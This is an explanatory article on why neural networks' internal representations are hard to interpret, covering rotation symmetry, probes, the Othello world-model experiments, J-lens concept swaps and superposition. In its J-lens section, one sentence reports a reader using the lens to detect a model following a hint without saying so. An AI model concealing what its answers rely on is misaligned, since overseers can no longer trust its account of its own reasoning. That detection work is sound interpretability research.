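# Why the Internal Representations of Neural Networks Are Hard to Explain

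## What a trained network contains and what explaining it would mean

An artificial neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers. It takes in an image or a piece of text as a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds them in a series of stages called layers. The last layer gives an output, such as a label for the image or a guess at the next word. The adjustable numbers are the *weights*, or parameters. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed when people use the network. The *activations* are the numbers that the calculation produces along the way for a particular input.

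Anyone with a copy of a network can print out every weight and, for any input, every activation. Yet the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, begins by saying of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Following one sentence through a model helps show how both can be true.

### One sentence through a transformer

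Most current language models are transformers. Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", a transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each of the five words is one token. A table of weights, the embedding, holds a vector (a list of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the vectors for these five. Each vector starts a *residual stream*, the running vector at one token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It is the sum of the original embedding and whatever the layers have added so far, and does no processing of its own. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

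Two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at "in" with the key at each of the five positions, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. The head converts the five dot products into positive shares that sum to one. If "Tower" gets a share of 0.9, what the head adds to the stream at "in" comes mostly from the value at "Tower". Information about the tower can therefore reach the position where the network predicts the next word.

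An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and consists of *neurons*, typically four times as many as the residual stream has dimensions. A neuron in its simplest form takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to produce one number, its activation. One common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without the nonlinear function, successive matrices would multiply out into a single matrix, and the extra MLP layers would add nothing. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron's effect as adding its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream.

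GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 of these attention-and-MLP layers. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "in" into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. A well-trained model gives "Paris" the highest probability.

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction was. If the training text continues with "Paris" and the model gave that word a probability of 0.2, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.8 it would be 0.22. *Gradient descent* calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each weight w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. This is repeated over an enormous amount of text.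 Nobody writes a rule about landmarks and cities, and the loss depends only on the model's predictions, however the weights produce them.

### Why the numbers are not an explanation

Suppose someone wants to know why a model answered "Paris". One complete answer is a list of every multiplication and addition between the input and the output. The list is correct, but it doesn't show which of the billions of steps mattered, or whether the model would give the same answer in French. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues compare the task to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, which is also fully visible. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a person once wrote the program's source code, with named variables, and a network has no such original to recover.

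There is also a more exact obstacle, which is that many of the numbers are arbitrary. A network with two hidden numbers is enough to show it. Let a matrix V turn the input x into a hidden vector h = Vx, and let a matrix W turn h into the output y = Wh. Now rotate the hidden vector by about 53 degrees, using the matrix Q with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and rotate the next weight matrix back to compensate:

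| | Original network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | (2, 1) | (0.4, 2.2) |
| Next weight matrix, by rows | (1, 1) and (3, −1) | (−0.2, 1.4) and (2.6, 1.8) |
| Output | (3, 5) | (3, 5) |

The rotated network replaces V with QV and W with WQᵀ. Qᵀ reverses the rotation Q, so QᵀQ cancels and (WQᵀ)(QV)x = WVx. Both networks therefore give the same output for every input, although the hidden numbers have all changed.

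Suppose a researcher had studied the original network and found that the first hidden number was large whenever the text was about France. In the rotated network, the first hidden number is 0.4, a blend of the old pair (0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1), so the finding no longer holds. Yet both networks give the same output for every input. The information about France is still there, but it now lies along a different *direction*, a fixed pattern across the hidden numbers. The old first axis, (1, 0), has become (0.6, 0.8), and the dot product of (0.4, 2.2) with (0.6, 0.8) is 2, the old value. Anyone who knows this direction can read the information, but there are infinitely many directions, and the hidden numbers alone don't reveal which one is right.

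A transformer's residual stream has the same freedom, so researchers say it has no "privileged basis", meaning no preferred axes. *ARO* (2026) states that the embedding, all the layers and the output matrix must share the same rotation. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer. Some use LayerNorm, which can prevent the rotation because it also subtracts the average of the coordinates, and this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. A simpler operation, RMSNorm, only divides by the vector's overall size, which a rotation doesn't change. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model as an RMSNorm one by folding the subtraction into neighbouring matrices, so that the stream can be rotated.

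Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, applied a random rotation to every matrix that touches the residual stream of a language model with 200 million parameters. This changed the model's loss by less than retraining it from a different random start would. The loss was about 3.02, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of roughly one in twenty. Rotation now has a practical use as well. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates large language models so that they can run on four-bit numbers.

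The axes of trained models are not entirely arbitrary, however. In large transformers, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues counted 20 to 60 coordinates with such outliers, out of 1,280, in a typical layer of their own model. If the axes were arbitrary, large values should spread out over many coordinates. They then trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as those without the rotation, and the values in the stream no longer had heavy tails. The model therefore doesn't need the favoured axes, and something in training produces them as a side effect. The provisional explanation is Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, a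 follow-up post, explains how Adam differs from plain gradient descent with a thought experiment in which the parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterwards. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would without the rotations, but Adam gives a different one. An unusually large coordinate is therefore evidence about the training method and may not represent a concept.

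MLP neurons are different because they apply a nonlinear function. Suppose two neurons have the weighted sums (2, −1). ReLU turns these into (2, 0). If the sums are first rotated with the same Q, they become (2, 1), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (2, −1) instead of (2, 0). The network now computes something else. Neurons can be reordered freely but not blended, so each neuron's axis is part of the computation in a way that a residual-stream coordinate is not. This gives researchers a reason to look at neurons one at a time, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find one concept in each.

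### Features, circuits and experiments on them

Researchers hope to find *features*, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, whatever part or direction carries them. A feature can be as simple as an edge at a certain angle in an image. An *abstract* feature stays the same across inputs that differ on the surface. For example, one direction might respond to the Eiffel Tower in English, in French, and in a description that never names it. A *circuit* is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that carries out one computation.

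Both ideas took their present form in work on image models around 2020. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and proposed that features are directions and that weights connect them into circuits whose algorithms a person can read. In one circuit, wheel and window features combine to detect a car. They called these claims speculative, but they also set a demanding standard for an explanation. They worked out how certain neurons detect curves, then used that understanding to choose all the weights of a curve detector by hand, and the result closely imitated the original. The attempt to reverse engineer networks from their internal parts in this way is called *mechanistic interpretability*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues extended it to transformers in 2021.

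Knowing what makes a neuron respond is not enough to show what it does, so researchers rely on interventions. In *ablation*, they remove a component and check what changes. The review *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives the two usual methods: setting the component's activations to zero, or replacing them with their average over many inputs. If a model no longer outputs "Paris" after a certain attention head is removed, the head affected that output, but the ablation doesn't show how.

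*Activation patching* is more selective, since it copies an activation from one run of the network into another. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates it with the tower sentence. Researchers first run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", which should give "Rome". Finally, they run the Colosseum sentence again, replacing the activation at one layer and one token position with the saved one. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in this context, to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Researchers repeat the procedure across layers and positions to find which activations carry the difference. They can also copy activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that this shows which activations break the original answer when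 they change.

The choice of sentences determines what such an experiment can detect. Both examples concern a famous building and call for a city, so a component that only registers "a city comes next" will have much the same activation in both runs, and patching it will change almost nothing, even if the component is important. Patching also locates information without showing how the network computed it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore requires four results together for strong evidence of a circuit: patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect holds on examples not used to form the hypothesis.

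### Three separate questions

A full explanation of a network would have to settle which of its parts carry its concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a survey by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and many other institutions, lists this among the field's central open problems. It describes reverse engineering as splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. The first step is already difficult, because networks do not divide neatly into the obvious units, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, and researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature". A network may also store more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks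 that rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that plain MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those autoencoders do, so the choice of parts is still far from settled.

Explaining how the parts of a network combine into computations is a different problem from identifying the parts, but it depends on identifying them correctly. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five unrelated meanings connects to another neuron with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider them one by one. Even if each part had a single clear meaning, a list of the parts would not explain the computation, because it would not show how they connect.

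An explanation also has to account for *generalisation*, correct performance on inputs that were not in the training data. Two networks might both complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", one because it has stored the sentence as a string and the other because it has linked the tower to its city. The second can also complete "The iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built stands in". Their loss on the original sentence can be identical, so the loss on that sentence does not steer gradient descent towards the second network. Yet large models can handle many sentences that nobody has written before. A perfect map of the finished circuits would show *how* such a model handles a new sentence, but the map alone could not show why training produced those circuits when a store of memorised answers would have fitted the same examples. Sharkey and colleagues note that theories of generalisation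 have yet to be connected with the study of what is inside the network.

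## Evidence that networks form abstract concepts

If a network has linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris, something in its activations should represent the tower regardless of how the sentence is worded. Researchers first try to identify this representation in the activations. Then they alter it and check whether the output changes accordingly.

### Probes and interventions

The usual reading tool is a *linear probe*, a very small classifier that takes an activation vector h and computes

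p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is a direction, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. To build a probe for "this text is about France", a researcher might run the network on a thousand sentences about France and a thousand about other countries, save the vector at each sentence's last token, and label it 1 for France or 0 for other countries. Gradient descent adjusts w and b until p is close to the labels, while the network's own weights stay fixed. In the rotated network of the previous section, the dot product with the France direction was 2. With that direction as w and b = −1, the probe gives σ(1), or about 0.73.

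The researcher then tests the probe on new sentences, preferably ones that look quite different. If a probe trained on English text also works on Japanese text, it can't be relying on the spelling of "France".

A probe can also reach high accuracy by learning the task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the concept. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving every word a random label, so that "cat" is always a 7 and "run" always a 3, and training a second probe on those labels. The network's training could not have organised its activations around these labels, so the second probe's accuracy measures how much it can memorise. They called the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the random one *selectivity*. On parts of speech, a linear probe and a probe with a hidden layer were about equally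 accurate, but the second learned far more of the random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the network.

Even a selective probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Suppose a network holds two copies of a concept, h = (c, c), and the next layer multiplies the first copy by 1 and the second by 0. A probe that reads the second copy is right every time, but changing that copy would never change the output.

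For this reason researchers also intervene on the activations. The simplest method replaces h with h + αw, which pushes the activation along the probe's direction. Setting α to (s − w · h − b) / |w|² brings the score w · h + b to a chosen value s. If the output changes as expected for the concept, the network uses something along that direction. It may not be exactly the concept, because w also picks up whatever tended to accompany France in the training sentences, such as wine. A large α can also produce activations unlike any that occur naturally.

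### The board inside an Othello model

The best-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello. Two players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from random legal games. The lists contained only the names of squares and did not describe the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move about once in 10,000 times.

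Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty were wrong on about 20% of squares, while probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7%. Li and colleagues then altered the activations until the probe classified one square differently. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could reach that position. The edits reduced the average number of errors in the model's predicted set of legal moves, judged against the edited board, from about 2.6 to about 0.1.

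Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is therefore "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no single direction stands for black throughout a game. Linear probes trained on "mine" and "yours" labels were right about 99% of the time, and adding a multiple of a probe's direction to the network's activations was enough to change its representation of the board. The first probes failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

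*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong by several interpretability researchers, examines how the model works out the board. It describes a neuron that became active when a disc had just landed on A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied. The neuron then pushed the board representation towards flipped discs along that line. The same pattern elsewhere on the board did not activate it. The researchers' best guess was that the model has many such local rules and no general procedure for flipping discs, although they could not rule one out. Later layers use the board state however the model computes it, so both findings can be true.

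### Directions, circles and curves

The "mine" and "yours" directions fit a more general idea, the *linear representation hypothesis*. In its common form, an activation vector is approximately a sum

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

in which each dᵢ is a fixed direction for one feature and each aᵢ is the strength of that feature. This combines two claims that can fail separately. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional, so that one number on one direction is enough to describe it. The second is that features add up: the term for "France" is the same whether or not the sentence is also in the past tense.

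Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found exceptions to the first claim. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in the right order, with Sunday next to Monday. The months form a circle too. Specifying a position on a circle takes two numbers, so the term for a day is r(cos θ · u + sin θ · v), where u and v are perpendicular directions and θ is the day's angle. This term can still be added to the others, so the circle is not evidence against the second claim. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also use the circles to answer questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Moving the activation around the circle changed their answers to match the new position.

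A linear probe for "Monday" would work on such a circle. Along the direction pointing at Monday, Monday scores 1 and its nearest neighbours, about 51° away, score about 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from the other days. A successful linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional.

Work from 2025 found more elaborate shapes. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, describes the activations for numbers in three mid-sized models as a helix, which combines circles of several periods, including 10 and 100, with a straight line for the number's size. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, from Anthropic, examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model tracks how many characters the current line contains, and the activations for successive counts trace a curve that winds through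 about six dimensions. This keeps nearby counts similar and distant ones easy to distinguish without using a separate direction for every count. Some attention heads rotate this curve relative to a similar one for the line width, which lets the model detect when the line is nearly full.

There are also networks that encode information in a vector's size rather than its direction. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence. The smallest networks marked a token's place in the sequence by the size of its vector, while larger ones used separate directions. So far, the claim that language models combine features by addition has held up better than the claim that each feature needs only one dimension.

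### One concept in several languages

Translation is a good test of abstraction because it changes the words but keeps the meaning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. They found the model's features with a learned dictionary and linked them in attribution graphs, methods that later sections explain. All three prompts activated the same features for smallness, opposites and largeness, while separate features tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, the model gave a synonym of "small" in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", it gave the word for "cold" in each language.

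The sharing of features between languages was greatest in the middle layers. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku's shared features are connected more directly to English outputs than to outputs in other languages, so it is not entirely neutral between languages.

### The Jacobian lens

All of these experiments require someone either to pick a concept in advance or to train and label a dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) avoids both by giving every token in the model's vocabulary its own direction at each layer. Most of its experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

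They started from the *logit lens*, an older method that applies the model's final output matrix W_U to the residual stream of a middle layer, as though the remaining layers did nothing. It works reasonably well in late layers and badly in early ones, because the layers in between change how the stream encodes its information. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, adds an estimate of what those layers do. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Its entries say how much each number in the final stream would change if one number at layer ℓ moved slightly. Gurnee and colleagues calculated this table for source positions t and for positions t′ at or after them, in 1,000 prompts, and took the average:

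J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The readout for an activation h is softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)), where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves h unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

The averaging is essential because it favors directions with consistent effects. A small push that raises the score of "spider" by 1 in nearly every context, either immediately or a few words later, has an average effect of about 1, while a push that raises the score by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another has an average effect of zero. The row of W_U J_ℓ for "spider" is the direction that raises its score most on average, and Gurnee and colleagues call it the J-lens vector for that token.

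*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, gives a small example from Gemma 3 4B, an open 34-layer model from Google. For the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24. In the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26, shortly before "eight" at layer 29.

A vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so unrestricted sums of J-lens vectors could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only sums of a few vectors, typically no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. The set of all such sums is the *J-space*. The J-space part of an activation is the closest point in that set, and the remainder lies outside it.

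### Swapping one concept for another

To swap two concepts, they measured how much of an activation lay along each of two J-lens vectors and exchanged the amounts. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 and 5, and everything else about it stays the same. (The two vectors are not perpendicular, so the amounts come from c = V⁺h, where V has the vectors as its columns and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The new activation is h + V(c′ − c), where c′ is c with its entries exchanged.)

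Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered 6, although the prompt names neither animal. They repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer matching the replacement ranked first in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

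Swapping the animals took effect about 17 percent earlier than swapping the answers directly. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both swaps should begin to work at the same depth. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, found this evidence convincing in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request. His group replicated several of the experiments on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but the result was less clear there. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step.

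If a concept is more than a cue for one answer, the same edit should also work across different questions. Replacing France with China changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to Beijing, Chinese and Asia. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit could have changed at most one answer. But this kind of swap is unreliable. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the answer matching the new concept ranked first 76 times, or 101 times when the swap was twice as strong. The swap failed mostly where the original concept's J-lens vector was already weak, and it worked worst for number words.

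In one swap, Gurnee and colleagues asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing them with "long" and "longer" changed the answer from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). Nanda thought this less convincing, since the vectors for an English word and its Chinese translation probably overlap, and English tokens may rank higher just because they are more common.

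The lens selects directions by their effect on the output, so we would expect pushing along them to change the output. A stricter test starts from concept vectors built without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues built such vectors by averaging activations, much as a simple probe would, and split each one into its J-space part and the remainder. They then used the parts in two tasks. In the first, the model silently chose an item from a category, such as sports, and then named it. In the second, it answered two-step questions like the one about the spider.

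| What they exchanged | Naming an item: replacement among the top five outputs | Two-step question: answer matches the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the averaged vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the averaged vector | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part made up only 6–7% of the averaged vectors' variance (roughly, their squared length) in the naming task, and typically 10–15% in the two-step task. The remainder's 28% also depended on J-space. It fell to 6% when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values so that later layers could not rebuild the concept there.

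### What survives without J-space

A model can also use a concept without going through J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in J-space. When asked to name the language, the model then answered French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

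The contrast is even sharper for line length. When Sonnet 4.5 only continues a text of fixed width, almost no number words appear in the J-lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties does not move the line breaks. When the model is asked how long the line is, the count appears in the lens, and the same swap changes the answer from 46 to 65. The model clearly has the count in both cases. It may be represented as the curve found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which would mean that the J-lens misses this kind of representation.

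In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They spared vectors for any token that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, to avoid deleting the answer itself. With the widest band, accuracy on two-step questions dropped almost to zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies, trivia, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The deletion barely affected sentiment classification, grammaticality judgements, multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. The researchers interpret the written steps as replacing intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold in J-space.

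Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict whether a new task will need J-space. Trivia and multiple-choice questions both draw on stored facts, for example, but only performance on trivia collapsed.

### How much the lens leaves out

In the middle layers, around 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position. Together they explain at most 10% of the activation variance beyond what random directions would explain. *J-Space* cautions that variance does not translate directly into an amount of information, and the experiments above support this, since a small share of the variance had most of the effect. There may be fewer than 25 ideas at a typical position, because several tokens are often facets of the same thing, as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues point out in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

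Much of what lies outside J-space seems to be syntax and bookkeeping, but anything that lacks a one-token name also lies outside it. For example, "prompt injection" appears as two separate words, with nothing to show that they belong together. The readouts make little sense in roughly the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether meaningful content is absent there or present in a form that the lens cannot read.

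Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it more for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The lens takes few resources to build, and Nanda's group used 25 short prompts instead of 1,000. A reader who commented on the review used the lens on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect when the model was following a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746, against 0.690 for a baseline that only counted words, but the difference was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

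*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), by a self-described beginner, reports a more negative result. It fitted the lens to two small GPT-2 models using between 30 and 150 text sequences. The logit lens recovered the model's next token better than the J-lens in all 11 layers tested of the smaller model and in 22 of 23 layers of the larger one. The J-lens isn't quite meant for this task, because an intermediate such as "spider" is not the next token. But the J-lens was also worse at predicting the following five tokens, which should have suited it better. The logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and Gurnee and colleagues had left open whether small models have a comparable J-space. The result therefore limits how far their claims extend but doesn't refute them for large models.

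### Do different networks form the same concepts?

If abstract concepts reflect regularities in the world, networks trained separately might arrive at similar ones. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that they do, and that image models and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. Because two networks use different axes, researchers compare relations between inputs instead of comparing activations number by number. For instance, they might take the ten photographs nearest to a given one in an image model and check whether their captions are also the ten nearest to that photograph's caption in a language model.

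Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. With a fixed number of examples, several popular scores rise with the width of the networks, even if the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers often report the highest-scoring pair. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples, so that each photograph had the wrong caption, and measured how high the score went by chance. For shared nearest neighbours, the chance level is low and does not depend on width. It is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n examples, or 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,001 examples. After the correction, the trend towards convergence largely disappeared from scores that compare all the examples at once. Agreement remained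 about which examples are nearest neighbours, but not about how far away they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison mixes up two differences between the scores. Those that survived were local and ignored exact distances, while those that failed were global and depended on them. The paper therefore introduced a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, it connects all n examples using the n − 1 links with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two models share. With the same correction for chance, agreement still increased with the models' capability, but it weakened when the shared links also had to have similar lengths. This evidence suggests that networks converge on which things are related, and much less on how closely they are related.

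Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, applied the J-lens to the same question. For each model, they measured the similarity between the J-lens vectors of each pair of words, then compared the resulting tables of similarities between models. Unrelated tables score about 0 and proportional ones score 1. Language models from different families scored 0.78 in late layers, but much of that comes from the output matrix, which gives 0.64 without the layers. The score also stopped rising at about a billion parameters, so it shows that the models are similar but gives little support to the idea that they keep converging as they grow.

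Murphy and Brostow used 6,000 words to fit a single rotation from one language model's vectors to another's, then applied it to the vectors for 300 other words. Adding a rotated vector to the second model changed the scores of other words in much the same pattern as adding that model's own vector (a rank correlation of 0.72 in late layers, against 0.78 for the best linear map). A similar rotation mapped the difference between the vectors for "elephant" and "dog" from a text-only model into a model that accepts images, which then reported an elephant in a photograph of a dog.

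That second model was trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match. Between image classifiers that had never seen text, the transfer worked in both directions but had only 20–23% of the effect of the receiving model's own vector. About two-thirds of that effect also went to closely related classes, so the transferred concept was often closer to "some kind of dog" than to a particular breed. Even agreement between language models may partly reflect similar training text and tasks.

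A rotation can carry "elephant" from one model to another without anyone knowing how either model recognises an elephant. Likewise, the swaps are good evidence that a model can form an abstract intermediate concept, such as the unnamed spider, and that the model's answer can depend on that concept. But they don't show how the model got from the words about webs to the spider, and Gurnee and colleagues have not identified the mechanism that puts a concept into J-space. Nanda therefore describes the J-lens as a method for finding variables, not the algorithms that compute them. In preliminary results, Nanda's group found a possible exception in Qwen, where Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appear after ambiguous sentences and may mark a step where the model works out the context.

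The J-lens can show the order of a model's arithmetic steps without showing how the model computes each one. When Opus 4.5 works through "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7", the number 21 reaches the top of the J-lens first, then 42, then 49. The readout would look the same whether the model got 21 from a stored table of sums, from rotations like those that Kantamneni and Tegmark describe, or from several rough rules that happen to agree.

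## Whether single neurons carry single concepts

A transformer has only its attention heads and MLP neurons to get from words about webs to the idea of a spider. The neurons look like the easier place to start. The nonlinear function applied to each neuron fixes the axes, so a finding about one neuron doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. If every neuron stood for one concept, a researcher could name them all and then read the weights between them.

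In 2020, *Zoom In* described a neuron in InceptionV1, neuron 55 in layer 4e, that responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called *polysemantic*. The same paper showed a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Later layers could presumably recover the feature from those neurons.

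The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons was *superposition*, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines the two separately, and neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons carry two features, one along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and the other along (−0.8, 0.6). Both neurons respond to both features, but rotating the axes gives each feature its own axis. Under superposition, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because there are more features than axes.

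### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in a very small network. Its input x is a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector Wx, and the same matrix, transposed, expands it again:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training makes the output x′ resemble the input by minimising

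L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the first sum runs over inputs, the second over features, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Five features in two dimensions are enough to show what happens. Each feature's column of W is a direction in the plane, and the five directions can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. If every column has length 1, the dot product is cos 72° = 0.309 for neighbouring features and cos 144° = −0.809 for non-neighbouring ones. Let the bias b be −0.309 for every feature.

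| Active features | WᵀWx | Output after bias and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 | (1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) |

When only feature 1 is active, each neighbouring feature receives an unwanted 0.309, which the bias removes exactly. The network outputs the right feature, but somewhat too weakly. When two neighbouring features are active, it outputs both correctly. But when features 1 and 3 are active, their directions add up to a vector that points in the direction of feature 2, so the network outputs feature 2, which is inactive, and misses features 1 and 3. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a similar example with words, in which "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple".

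How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five is active independently with probability p, the chance that two or more are active at once is

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴

This is about 0.1% for p = 0.01 and about 47% for p = 0.3.

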